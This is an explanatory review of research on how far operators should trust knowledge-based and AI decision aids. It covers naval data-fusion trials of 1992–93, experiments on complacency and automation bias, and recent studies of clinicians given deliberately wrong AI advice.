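# Operator trust in knowledge-based systems: blind trust, constant checking and their costs

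## What the operator of a knowledge-based system has to decide

A knowledge-based system, also called an expert system, is a computer program that draws conclusions about a situation from stored expert knowledge, usually in the form of rules. Most of the early research was on medical diagnosis, where a doctor usually has time to think about the program's suggestion. By the early 1990s, air forces and navies were building such programs for pilots and for the operators who track everything moving around a warship, all of whom have far less time. In both settings, the program's conclusion is a *hypothesis* because it may be wrong, and the *operator* who receives it is responsible for what follows. The operator therefore has to decide whether to accept the hypothesis or question it before making any decision about the patient or the aircraft.

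### From sensor reports to a label on a screen

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object forty miles away, and a second sensor detects a transmission on about the same bearing. A data-fusion program must first determine whether one object produced both reports. If the reports are consistent, the program joins them into a track, a running record of the object's position, course and speed. It then uses rules to compare the track with what experts know about ships and aircraft, such as how fast each kind moves, and assigns an identity, which includes both the type of craft and whether it is hostile.

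The operator sees the system's conclusion but little of how it was reached. "Seaworthy Trust", a 1994 paper by A. Simpson and G. N. Brander of Britain's Defence Research Agency, describes the Data Fusion Technology Demonstrator System, a prototype that naval operators tried out at sea in 1992 and 1993 (in Taylor and Reising, *The Human-Electronic Crew*, 1995). The system worked out several hypotheses but displayed only the best one. A single letter beside the track warned of certain problems, such as doubt over which reports belonged together. The system also scored the certainty of the hostility label in "penalty points", but operators had to open an explanation window to see the score. Two contacts with the same label could therefore look alike on the display even when the evidence for one was much weaker.

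Errors can enter at any stage. A sensor can misreport, the program can join reports from two aircraft into one track, or it can apply a rule to a case that nobody thought of when writing the rule. To check for errors, the operator can read the program's explanation, ask the officer of the watch whether anyone has seen the ship, or wait for the next sensor report. Each check takes time and attention and causes delay. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles during a one-minute check.

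### The argument of 1994

Simpson and Brander wrote for a workshop held in Cambridge from 27 to 30 September 1994. The Royal Air Force and the US Air Force had backed two earlier meetings, in 1988 and 1990, on what the organisers called the "human-electronic crew", a person and a program that share work as two crew members would. The first meeting was about whether the two could work together. The question for the third was "Can we trust the team?" Its organisers invited at most sixty people, including aircrew, cockpit designers and specialists in artificial intelligence. The aircrew had no objection to an electronic crewmember as long as it did not surprise them and they stayed in charge. Most of the papers concerned aircraft, but Simpson and Brander wrote about trust at sea.

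Their introduction describes two extremes: *blind trust*, in which the operator accepts every hypothesis, and *constant checking*, in which the operator questions every one. They argue that, since nobody has built an infallible system, the operator has to stay involved for situations the system cannot cope with, perhaps because its builders did not foresee them. Constant checking is, in their words, "equally undesirable" because it may increase the operator's workload or reduce performance below what the operator achieves without the system. They add that overconfidence may be less desirable than underconfidence because its consequences are potentially more harmful. Overconfidence here means that the operator has more confidence in the system than its performance warrants, and underconfidence means that the operator has less.

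These claims should remain tentative. The trials recorded how operators treated the system and what they thought of it, but did not compare them with the same operators working unaided or measure the harm from each kind of misplaced confidence.

The case against blind trust also requires more than the fact that the system can be wrong. Suppose the system is wrong once in a hundred times and an operator working alone is wrong once in ten. An operator who accepts every answer will make one error in a hundred, and one who overrules the system on hunches will probably make more. The argument against blind trust depends on unforeseen situations, where the operator can sometimes recognise that the program isn't equipped to handle the case and make a better decision.

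Simpson and Brander likewise say that an operator with an appropriate level of trust should accept hypotheses without question where the system is known to do at least as well as a person, and question the system elsewhere. Taken literally, this rule would have the operator accept everything from a system that does better than a person at everything, which would look just like blind trust to an observer. The difference would be in the operator's reasons. The paper is slightly inconsistent about whether those reasons matter. Its summary describes an operator who accepts everything without any basis, while its introduction counts the same behaviour as blind trust "with or without any basis". The simplest solution is to define blind trust as accepting every hypothesis without checking it, and to treat the operator's reasons as a separate matter.

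Simpson and Brander also do not explain how overconfidence can be the worse error if the two extremes are equally undesirable. The most natural reading is that they are comparing different things. Blind trust and constant checking are equally bad teamwork, because the human contributes no judgement in the first and the machine saves the human no work in the second. Overconfidence would be worse because it does more damage when something goes wrong. Their remark also covers milder cases, because an operator can be somewhat overconfident without accepting everything.

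Accepting and doubting the system's output can both do harm, so only evidence can show whether overconfidence does more. If the system labels an airliner hostile and the operator accepts the label, the ship may fire on civilians. But the ship may be lost if the operator takes too long to trust a correct label on an incoming missile.

### Trust, reliance, checking and rejection

Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and an act, which makes their findings hard to compare. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. In the sequence they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention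 may or may not lead to *reliance*, the behaviour of acting on what the system provides.

An operator who trusts the system may still not use it, because there is no time or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's self-confidence also affect use. In this scheme, Simpson and Brander's appropriate trust, a "willingness to accept" hypotheses, is closer to an intention than to an attitude. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) keeps Lee and See's definition and, like them, treats trust as one of many influences on what people do.

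Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. They reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI systems, and concluded that people's ratings of their own trust do not show whether they rely on the advice in the right cases. People may give a system a high rating only because it tends to agree with them.

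*Checking* a hypothesis means gathering evidence about it, while *rejecting* it means declining to act on it, usually by putting another in its place. An operator who opens the explanation for each of a hundred contacts and then accepts all hundred labels has checked constantly but rejected nothing. Another operator might think the program is useless and reject every label without checking any. Both might report low trust, but it would be a mistake to treat constant checking as constant rejection, because the first operator loses time and the second loses whatever the system got right.

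Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, argues that a confidence judgement concerns something specific, such as one hypothesis, while a trust judgement covers a whole pattern of behaviour and goes beyond the available evidence. An operator can trust the system in general and still have little confidence that a particular contact, flying straight and level along an air route, is hostile.

### The two ways to be wrong

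Whether it was a good idea to accept or reject a hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis was right, which gives four cases.

| | The operator accepts | The operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The hypothesis is right** | The operator benefits from the system | Under-reliance |
| **The hypothesis is wrong** | Over-reliance | The operator catches the error |

Raees and Papangelis use over-reliance and under-reliance in this sense for AI advice. Lee and See use an older pair of terms, *misuse* and *disuse*, which they take from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. These terms also cover how people treat a whole system. Lee and See's example of disuse is the paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers.

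If ninety of a hundred hypotheses are right, blind trust puts ninety in the top left cell and ten under over-reliance. Constant rejection produces ninety cases of under-reliance and catches the ten errors only by accident. Constant checking, by an operator whose checks never fail, produces no errors, but the table does not record the time that a hundred checks take. A researcher who counts only wrong acceptances and wrong rejections will therefore miss most of Simpson and Brander's objection to constant checking.

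The table does not show whether an operator who rejects a wrong hypothesis then enters the right answer. An operator may rightly reject "hostile" but enter "friendly" when the contact is neutral. The table also does not show whether an operator who accepts a hypothesis relied on the system or had already reached the same conclusion. To separate these two cases, some experimenters ask for a person's own answer first, then show the advice and record what changes. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures that count only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. The measures cover how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer and how often they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this approach, and another ten use the plain comparison in the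 table. An operator at sea who finds the label already on the display gives no such first answer, so agreement and reliance look the same in a log of the ship's system.

### What counts as a good team

Team performance is how well the operator and the system do the task together, measured by both speed and accuracy. Simpson and Brander compare it with *unaided performance*, which is what the operator achieves without the system. If the team does worse than this, the operator would do better working alone. The other benchmark is the system's performance alone, with every hypothesis accepted. An operator who trusts the system blindly gets exactly this accuracy, and so adds nothing to it.

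An operator and a system working together can do better than the operator alone but worse than the system alone. Suppose the operator alone identifies 80 contacts in a hundred correctly, the system alone 90, and the two together 85. The operator has overturned some of the system's correct hypotheses. For the two together to do better than either alone, the operator has to correct more of the system's wrong hypotheses than the number of right ones he or she overturns.

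How much the operator can improve on the system's score depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If the system gets ten contacts wrong, and all ten are among the twenty that the operator would also get wrong, the operator's own judgement cannot correct any of them. If none of their errors coincide, at least one of the two is right about every contact, so a perfect score is possible. The National Academies committee cites work with the same conclusion: when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated, it makes no difference how well the person's trust matches the machine's capabilities.

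The committee also cautions against applying either standard too narrowly, because it can make sense to rely on a system that does a task worse than the person would if this frees the person for something more important. An operator with forty contacts on the screen may reasonably accept a slightly worse label on a distant fishing boat in order to watch the aircraft.

### Matching trust to competence

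In this literature, the idea that trust should match what the machine can do goes back to a 1987 paper by B. M. Muir on trust between humans and machines. Simpson and Brander cite it for their idea of an appropriate level of trust, and Lee and See cite it for the term *calibration*, the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Muir also held that each person has a "criterion of competence", a level of performance below which they will judge a system untrustworthy. Two operators with the same experience of the same program may therefore treat it quite differently.

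A single overall level of trust is too coarse, and Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how precisely trust follows changes in the system's capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when the sensors degrade. *Functional specificity* is how far an operator trusts each function separately, for example trusting the program to merge radar reports but not to judge hostility.

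Even perfect calibration gives the operator little to act on without information about individual hypotheses. An operator may correctly believe that the system is right nine times in ten, but then the odds that its hypothesis is right are nine to one for every contact. If the stakes are also the same, the operator has no reason to check one hypothesis rather than another, and can only accept them all, check them all, or check some at random. *Selective checking* means questioning the hypotheses that are likely enough to be wrong, or harmful enough if wrong, to justify the check. When the stakes are the same, it requires *discrimination*, the ability to tell right hypotheses from wrong ones, which an operator can lack even when well calibrated on average.

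## How naval operators treated a data fusion system at sea

Most of the operators who tried out the Data Fusion Technology Demonstrator System in 1992 and 1993 thought they knew how accurate it was overall, but most were also unsure whether it was predictable. Simpson and Brander's paper in Taylor and Reising covers how far these operators trusted the system, how often they looked at its explanations, and when they overrode it.

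### The research behind the system

The system came from work at the Admiralty Research Establishment, a government laboratory at Portsdown, near Portsmouth, which later became part of the Defence Research Agency. *Towards knowledge-based naval command systems* (Byrne, Miles and Lakin, 1989) divided naval command and control into four tasks: data fusion; situation assessment, which follows fusion and works out what the identified ships and aircraft intend; committing weapons and other resources against a threat; and planning ahead so that those resources are available. The laboratory was working on all four, and Byrne and colleagues proposed taking some of this work to sea.

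Logica's *SANDERLING Final Report* (1990) set out a further three-year research programme, worth about £7 million, that the laboratory planned jointly with the American missile-defence organisation. The report gave 1991 as the expected date for demonstrating data fusion and 1995 as the date by which the navy would need it in service.

Logica estimated that about 100 track reports would reach the program every second, producing roughly one significant change per second in the picture. If an operator took a minute to check one change, about sixty more would arrive. These were planning figures, and the real rates during the trials may have been lower, but at close to that pace nobody could check every hypothesis for long. Logica also warned that some of the most critical decisions would have to be made too quickly for the system to produce high-quality information, so operators would have very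 little time to check the hypotheses that most needed it.

### The two trials

At sea, operators could override the system by joining or separating reports and by changing the hostility or type it had assigned to a track. The explanation window offered eight kinds of explanation, arranged in a hierarchy of pages.

The two main trials took place in June 1992 and February 1993. The second produced the most important data because it was the longest exercise in which operators used the system, and by then they had more experience with it. The researchers set no tasks, since they wanted to see what operators would choose to do with the technology. They used questionnaires and semi-structured interviews to find out what operators thought, and video recordings and software logs to find out what they did.

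The main questionnaire results were:

| Question | After June 1992 | After February 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust the system? | 50% yes, 25% no, 25% unsure | 40% yes, 20% no, 40% unsure |
| Do you know how accurate it is? | 50% yes, 50% no | 90% yes, 10% no |
| Is it predictable? | 25% most of the time, 75% unsure | 20% not always, 80% unsure |
| How often do you ask for explanations? | 75% often, 25% not very often | 40% very often, 50% often, 10% not very often |
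| Does it reason as you do? | 75% sometimes, 25% never | 70% sometimes, 30% never |
| Would you accept a hypothesis if you disagreed with the reasoning? | 50% sometimes, 50% never | 60% sometimes, 40% never |

Simpson and Brander do not say how many people answered, but judging by the percentages, it was probably very few. Every percentage from the first trial is a multiple of 25, as it would be with four respondents. Nearly every percentage from the second is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten respondents. The exception is one question where 38% gave the same answer, which fits three people out of eight if two did not reply. A larger group could also produce these percentages by chance.

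If it is right, the share of operators who were unsure whether they trusted the system rose from 25% to 40%. Simpson and Brander describe a general trend towards being more unsure, but if one more of the four operators in the first trial had been unsure, the share would have fallen from 50% to 40%. They also mention changes in personnel, so the two groups may have included different people. The safest reading is that more operators trusted the system than distrusted it in both trials, and that many were unsure.

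Even so, the operators were less distrustful than earlier research would suggest. Sheridan and Hennessey had found that people who supervise automated equipment, particularly novices, lean towards distrust. Simpson and Brander suggest that these operators differed because they were new to the system but not to their jobs. Some said in interviews that their training had taught them not to trust a computer. The operators generally expected the system to work at first, but said they would quickly come to distrust it if it did not.

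### Knowing how often, but not when

After the second trial, 90% of operators thought they knew how accurate the system was, yet 80% were unsure whether it was predictable. Simpson and Brander conclude that operators had learned how often the system was wrong but could not predict when, and so lacked "calibrated trust". As Lee and See use the term, though, these operators could have been well calibrated and still unable to tell which of the system's hypotheses were wrong.

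The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Operators said that they knew the system's accuracy, but the paper does not report it, so their claim cannot be checked. The researchers also did not test how well operators could predict the system's errors. Someone who is unsure whether a system is predictable might still do better than chance at spotting its mistakes. The operators' doubts may also have been well founded, because the system did not always reach the same hypothesis from the same data.

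Some of the system's errors were predictable. Operators complained that it labelled ships moving at 25 knots as aircraft. An operator who has noticed this can quickly correct the label and has no reason to trust the system less about everything else. One operator said he trusted the system as long as he knew why it was wrong.

Simpson and Brander do not go as far as he did. They point out that a system could be predictably incorrect, and argue that it must also do its job competently before anyone can trust it. This seems right, because a program that predictably mislabelled every contact would save its operator no work. But predictability also matters. Simpson and Brander cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which a small variable error had the same effect on operators' trust as a large constant one.

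The paper's conclusion that accuracy and predictability were "the most important factors" in trust is harder to defend. Operators named both in interviews, along with their prior expectations, the system's way of making decisions and its explanations. But Simpson and Brander report that none of these was related to whether operators said they trusted the system. With so few respondents, the questionnaires could easily have missed a real relationship, but they also could not establish which factor mattered most. The ranking depends largely on the interviews and on Muir's earlier theory of trust.

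### Explanations that operators rarely opened

After the second trial, 90% of operators said they used the system's explanations often or very often, but the software logs and video recordings showed that they rarely did. During the recorded periods, nobody opened the window with the penalty points, the system's score for the certainty of a hostility label.

Simpson and Brander consider several reasons for this low use. Lack of time is a more plausible reason than difficulty in getting at the explanations, and operators' comments partly support it. After the second trial, 30% of operators called access easy, 60% all right and only 10% difficult, though operators did say that the lower pages of the hierarchy took a long time to reach. The designers had expected that operators would often be too busy to read explanations, and hoped that they would use quiet periods to build up trust for the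 busy ones.

The explanations may also have left out things operators wanted to know. No operator wanted anything more from them after the first trial, but 38% did after the second. Very few could say what was missing, and most of those who tried said they would use their own instinct, which an explanation page can't provide.

The system's display was probably part of the problem too. In interviews, operators asked for a clearer display of the system's certainty, preferably a graph. They also wanted to see how many penalty points each piece of evidence had contributed. One said he weighted evidence according to his experience, knowledge and prejudice, but could not see what weights the system used.

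The last possibility is that operators "knew" a hypothesis was wrong and did not care how the system had produced it. Habit may have made this more likely. One operator saw no reason to question this system when he accepted the output of other equipment, which he had no way to question.

Simpson and Brander think that several of these reasons applied together, but the major problem they identify is that the explanations were mainly there to help developers examine how the data fusion software was performing. A developer looking for a fault needs to know which rules the program applied, but a list of rules may not help an operator much in deciding whether to believe the label. Before the trials, Jenkins and Kennedy (1990), in *SANDERLING Final Report*, had judged the demonstrator's physical interface already well developed and had given higher priority to research on supporting its users.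 The trials suggest that this was the right priority.

These reasons explain why operators seldom opened the explanations, but not why they said they opened them often, which the paper leaves unresolved. Part of the gap may come from the word "often", which could mean once a watch to one person and once every few contacts to another. The paper gives no count for "rarely" either. Operators may also have remembered the few explanations that mattered and forgotten the many contacts for which they never looked. The gap is a reason for caution about the other questionnaire answers, most of which the researchers could not compare with a log.

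### Disagreeing with the reasoning

After the second trial, 40% of operators said they would never accept a hypothesis if they disagreed with its reasoning, and the other 60% said they sometimes would. Disagreement was probably common, since 30% said the system never reasoned as they did and the rest said only that it sometimes did.

It can be sensible for operators to reject a conclusion because of how the program reached it. If the program ignored something the operator knows to be relevant, its conclusion is less likely to be right. But a program can also reach a correct conclusion in a way no operator would, and rejecting it for that reason is under-reliance. Simpson and Brander acknowledge that a program may have to work differently from people to improve on what they do. Operators who accept only reasoning like their own would then reject the system's help where it would be most useful.

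It is hard to tell how often this happened, because the question was hypothetical. Operators who rarely opened an explanation would also rarely have seen the reasoning they said they would reject.

One operator was more flexible, saying that his willingness to accept such a hypothesis would depend on the tactical situation and on what might happen if it were wrong. Another disagreement also seems to have been about consequences. The system always displayed one class of contact as "unknown", while an operator wanted it shown as "suspect" until something proved otherwise. Both labels could be consistent with the evidence. The operator may have wanted the display to err on the side of caution, in which case a better explanation of the system's reasoning would not have resolved the disagreement.

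### When operators overrode the system

The logs of the second trial contain 818 attempts to change a contact's hostility and 648 attempts to change its type. Operators also joined and separated sensor reports by hand. Every operator in both trials said they would change a hypothesis, although they would generally need to be very certain that the system was wrong.

Operators made many changes because they had information that the system did not. For example, the officer of the watch might have seen a ship, or someone might have reported it by voice. One operator thought there was almost always something relevant that the system could not take into account because the program had no way to represent it.

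Operators also applied different rules to the same data. They might give speed more weight in some situations than in others, whereas the system's weights stayed the same. Some relied on earlier events in the exercise and on how similar situations had usually developed.

Most operators, however, could not explain why they would change a hypothesis, except by citing a "gut feeling" or something similar. Simpson and Brander attribute this to people's reliance on context. They may well be right, because someone who has watched a contact for an hour can notice that its behaviour is odd without being able to say why. But an operator who wrongly overrides a correct label would also report a gut feeling, and might be just as certain. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the contact's true identity, and Simpson and Brander do not report how many of the changes were right.

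The totals are also a poor measure of distrust. Simpson and Brander had proposed that the type and frequency of operators' interventions would indicate how much they trusted the system. But operators sometimes joined tracks only to tidy up the display, and an operator who entered a visual sighting may not have disagreed with the system's reasoning, only supplied a fact it lacked. The paper also doesn't give the number of hypotheses the system displayed. The 1,466 attempted changes would mean that operators disputed up to about half of the hypotheses if there were 3,000, but less than 1% if there were 200,000.

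Simpson and Brander conclude that the operators neither trusted the system blindly nor questioned all its hypotheses. The operators' changes are good evidence that the group did not accept everything, although the totals do not show whether a few people made most of them. The evidence against constant checking is weaker, because operators rarely opened the explanations but could check in other ways. For example, an operator might ask the officer of the watch about a contact and then accept the system's label, and the software log would not record that check. The operators could have checked many more hypotheses than the logs show, though probably not all of them.

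If neither extreme occurred, the trials could not have shown what either one costs, even with the unaided comparison that they lacked.

To find out whether the operators improved on the system, the researchers would also have needed to know which changes were right. Suppose all 1,466 attempts succeeded. If 1,300 of them replaced a wrong label with a right one, the operators made the picture much more accurate. If only 500 did and the rest replaced right labels with wrong ones, the picture would have been more accurate if nobody had changed the labels.

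Poor sensor performance makes the results even harder to interpret because it affected the data fusion. An operator who overrode a label may have been correcting for bad data rather than bad reasoning. Simpson and Brander recommended further controlled studies of what influences trust, since sensor performance, personnel and training had all affected how operators dealt with the system.

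## How blind trust arises and what it costs

In laboratory experiments, unlike in the sea trials, the experimenter can decide when the system will be wrong and withhold the system from half the participants. The results suggest that blind trust usually begins without a decision to accept everything. An operator may start by checking the system's output, find nothing wrong, and turn to other work.

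### How checking stops

If a system labels contacts correctly 99 times in 100, a new operator who checks every label has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of finding no errors in the first fifty checks. At a minute per check, the operator will probably have spent fifty minutes confirming what was already on the display. Meanwhile, other work has been waiting, such as radio messages or a contact that has just changed course. The operator shifts attention to those tasks, where it makes a visible difference, and checks the labels less often and eventually stops.

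A wrong label looks like the correct ones that came before it. An operator who doesn't check it will learn of the error only if the consequences reveal it, and will otherwise remember the label as another success. The operator's confidence in the system can then keep growing without new evidence. This can happen even to a diligent operator who knows the system can make mistakes.

Researchers use two terms for what goes wrong when operators trust a system blindly. *Complacency* is monitoring the system too little, usually because attention has gone elsewhere, as when an operator stops looking at the raw radar returns. *Automation bias* is letting the system's output replace the search for evidence, as when an operator deciding whether a contact is hostile treats the system's label as the answer rather than as one piece of evidence among several. The same operator can easily do both.

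### Complacency needs something else to do

The first experiment to measure how complacency affects performance used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how many of these the participants noticed. In one condition, the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either low or high. In the other, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

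After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. People overlooked failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently with either routine, so the failures were not too hard to see.

The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so complacency seems to depend on how steady a system's reliability is as well as how high it is. Perhaps people form an impression of the system in the first few minutes and then stop updating it, while a change in reliability every ten minutes gives them a reason to look again.

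This conflicts slightly with the naval operators' wish for a predictable system, since operators may more easily stop watching a system that behaves consistently. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because operators can't tell from a constant failure rate when to watch.

### Missing what the system missed, and following it when it is wrong

Complacency and automation bias lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to respond to a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks an approaching aircraft because the program did not mark it. A *commission error* is following the system's wrong advice without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, as when an operator treats an airliner as hostile because the program labelled it so. Commission errors are a form of over-reliance. Omission errors are too, but only if the system's silence counts as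 a hypothesis that all is well.

People also overlook things without an automated aid, so a count of omissions proves little without a comparison. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator for eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. The experimenters warned these participants that the aid could fail in both ways and told them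 that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

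Neither group received a prompt for the six unannounced events, so the difference between 2.44 and 0.18 is good evidence that having the aid made people miss them. The wrong directives had a larger effect. Participants followed about two-thirds of them, although the correct information was on the same screen, and 23% followed all six.

Over all 100 events in the study by Skitka and colleagues, the group with the aid did better than the group without it by about five events. Its advantage may have been slightly larger, because the averages add up only if the unaided group received full marks for the six events on which the aided group got wrong directives. The abstract reports that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) likewise took the results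 as cause for alarm about cockpit design.

The aided group did not accept everything from this aid, but it gave almost exactly the 88 correct responses that doing so would have produced. On average, participants responded correctly to 5.64 of the twelve events on which the aid failed and incorrectly to 4.97 of the 88 on which it was right. Their own judgement therefore added less than one correct response in a hundred. A researcher who saw only the total could easily have concluded that they trusted the aid blindly.

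They seem to have gained little else from watching the gauges less. Their tracking was not significantly better than the unaided group's, and they reported the same effort and difficulty.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that participants, on average, underrated the aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong directives. The aid announced 94% of events and gave correct directives 94% of the time, but participants estimated both figures at about 82%. Over-reliance doesn't require overconfidence in a system's accuracy, and correcting an operator's estimate of that accuracy may do little to prevent over-reliance.

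Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests a different cause. An operator can think a machine is mediocre and still believe that watching the gauges is the machine's job. Skitka is less clear about whether belief in the aid's reliability affected errors. She writes that the participants who thought it most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table suggest the opposite.

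The participants were students earning course credit, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. People responsible for an aircraft or a ship might check the gauges more often.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

The students in this experiment knew from the start that the aid would sometimes fail, and then saw it fail repeatedly, unlike an operator whose system has never failed. To study that operator's situation, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined the first failure after people had repeatedly used a decision aid that worked correctly. They compared incorrect advice, which they link to automation bias, with missing advice, which they link to complacency.

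An operator who expects a recommendation for every problem will probably notice when none appears. The operator must then solve the problem without help, perhaps slowly and out of practice, but at least knows that it needs solving. Incorrect advice is harder to notice because it appears in the same place and form as correct advice.

Missing output is much harder to notice when a system only raises alarms, because the system is normally silent and a missed alarm looks the same as having nothing to report. The data fusion system at sea could mislabel a track or fail to form one from the sensor reports. An operator watching only the display would have had no obvious sign of a missing track.

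Skitka's figures allow a rough comparison, since her aid also failed in both ways. Participants followed 65% of the wrong directives and missed 41% of the unannounced events. Part of the gap is due to the scoring, which counted pressing any button, even the wrong one, as noticing the event.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes the wider pattern with an analogy: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls." By this analogy, as automation takes over more of the work, it should help more when it is correct and do more harm when it fails. The same could happen when a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a program makes five errors in a hundred labels and its operator catches four, so one gets through. A better version makes only three errors, but the operator checks less and catches one. Two errors now get through, so the team is less accurate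 with the better program. With other numbers the team would have become more accurate, so a designer needs to know how the operator's checking will change as well as how often the program will be right.

### Experts, practice and a second pair of eyes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices.

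Earlier researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's model treats them as overlapping results of how people divide their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation. For a naval operator, the personal factor might be a long-standing attitude to computers. The situation might include forty contacts and a busy radio, and the automation might be a program that has behaved the same way all week. These factors also affect one another. After a quiet week, the operator may think better of the program and look at it less, even if the number of contacts hasn't changed.

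The emphasis on attention helps explain their finding that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice makes people better at the task but leaves the same demands competing for their attention. If the system rarely fails, much of the practice also consists of checking and finding nothing wrong. The finding does not cover training that deliberately exposes operators to failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA supports most of this. She tested 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, again with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong directives. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, and participants told that they *must* verify directives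 did not differ significantly from those told only that they could.

Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced only one kind. Participants who received this explanation followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version. One possible reason is that a directive reminds people of what they learned, while an unannounced event does not. The claim that the bias "cannot be prevented" is fair if it means that training doesn't eliminate it, since the trained group still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but training can reduce it.

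The results also support the argument by Alberdi et al. (2009) that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make these errors and so lead to the wrong remedy. The term suggests that the person chose to rely on the machine, but someone who was looking at another part of the screen made no such choice. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

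Experience can still reduce the damage from blind trust, though it doesn't prevent all of it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

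### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT generates text from learned patterns rather than rules written by an expert. Its user, like the naval operator, must still decide whether to accept a conclusion or question it. A fluent answer might be harder to question than a label on a radar display. The review that describes Dratsch's experiment calls this concern plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

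*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest recent evidence on wrong advice, from a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. The recommendations contained no errors for half the physicians, while for the other half the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, graders did not know which group a physician belonged to.

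The group with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with correct advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

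Both averages include the three cases for which the advice was correct in both groups. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three cases, the loss on those was about twice the average, or roughly 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. The effect may have been even larger among participants who read the advice, because not everyone did. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

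However, the control group received correct advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the difference must be help that the second group did not receive. Suppose a physician would get a case wrong alone, right with correct advice, and wrong with flawed advice. Her case adds to the difference between the groups, even though the flawed advice left her no worse off than no advice would have. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians do with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether wrong advice is worse than none, which is what matters when comparing an operator's performance with unaided performance.

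The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a milder effect. In that study, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased responses markedly reduced the improvement.

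The training in the Pakistani trial didn't fully protect the physicians from blind trust, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Physicians without it might have done worse.

### When accepting without checking is reasonable

Accepting an output without checking it is not always a mistake. Suppose an operator checks one label in twenty at random, and this is the right amount for the time available. The operator will miss 95% of the system's errors, and anyone who later investigates one of those errors will find that nobody checked the label. The low rate of checking and the missed error do not prove complacency. The investigator would also have to show that the operator should have checked more, which depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error does and how much time a check takes.

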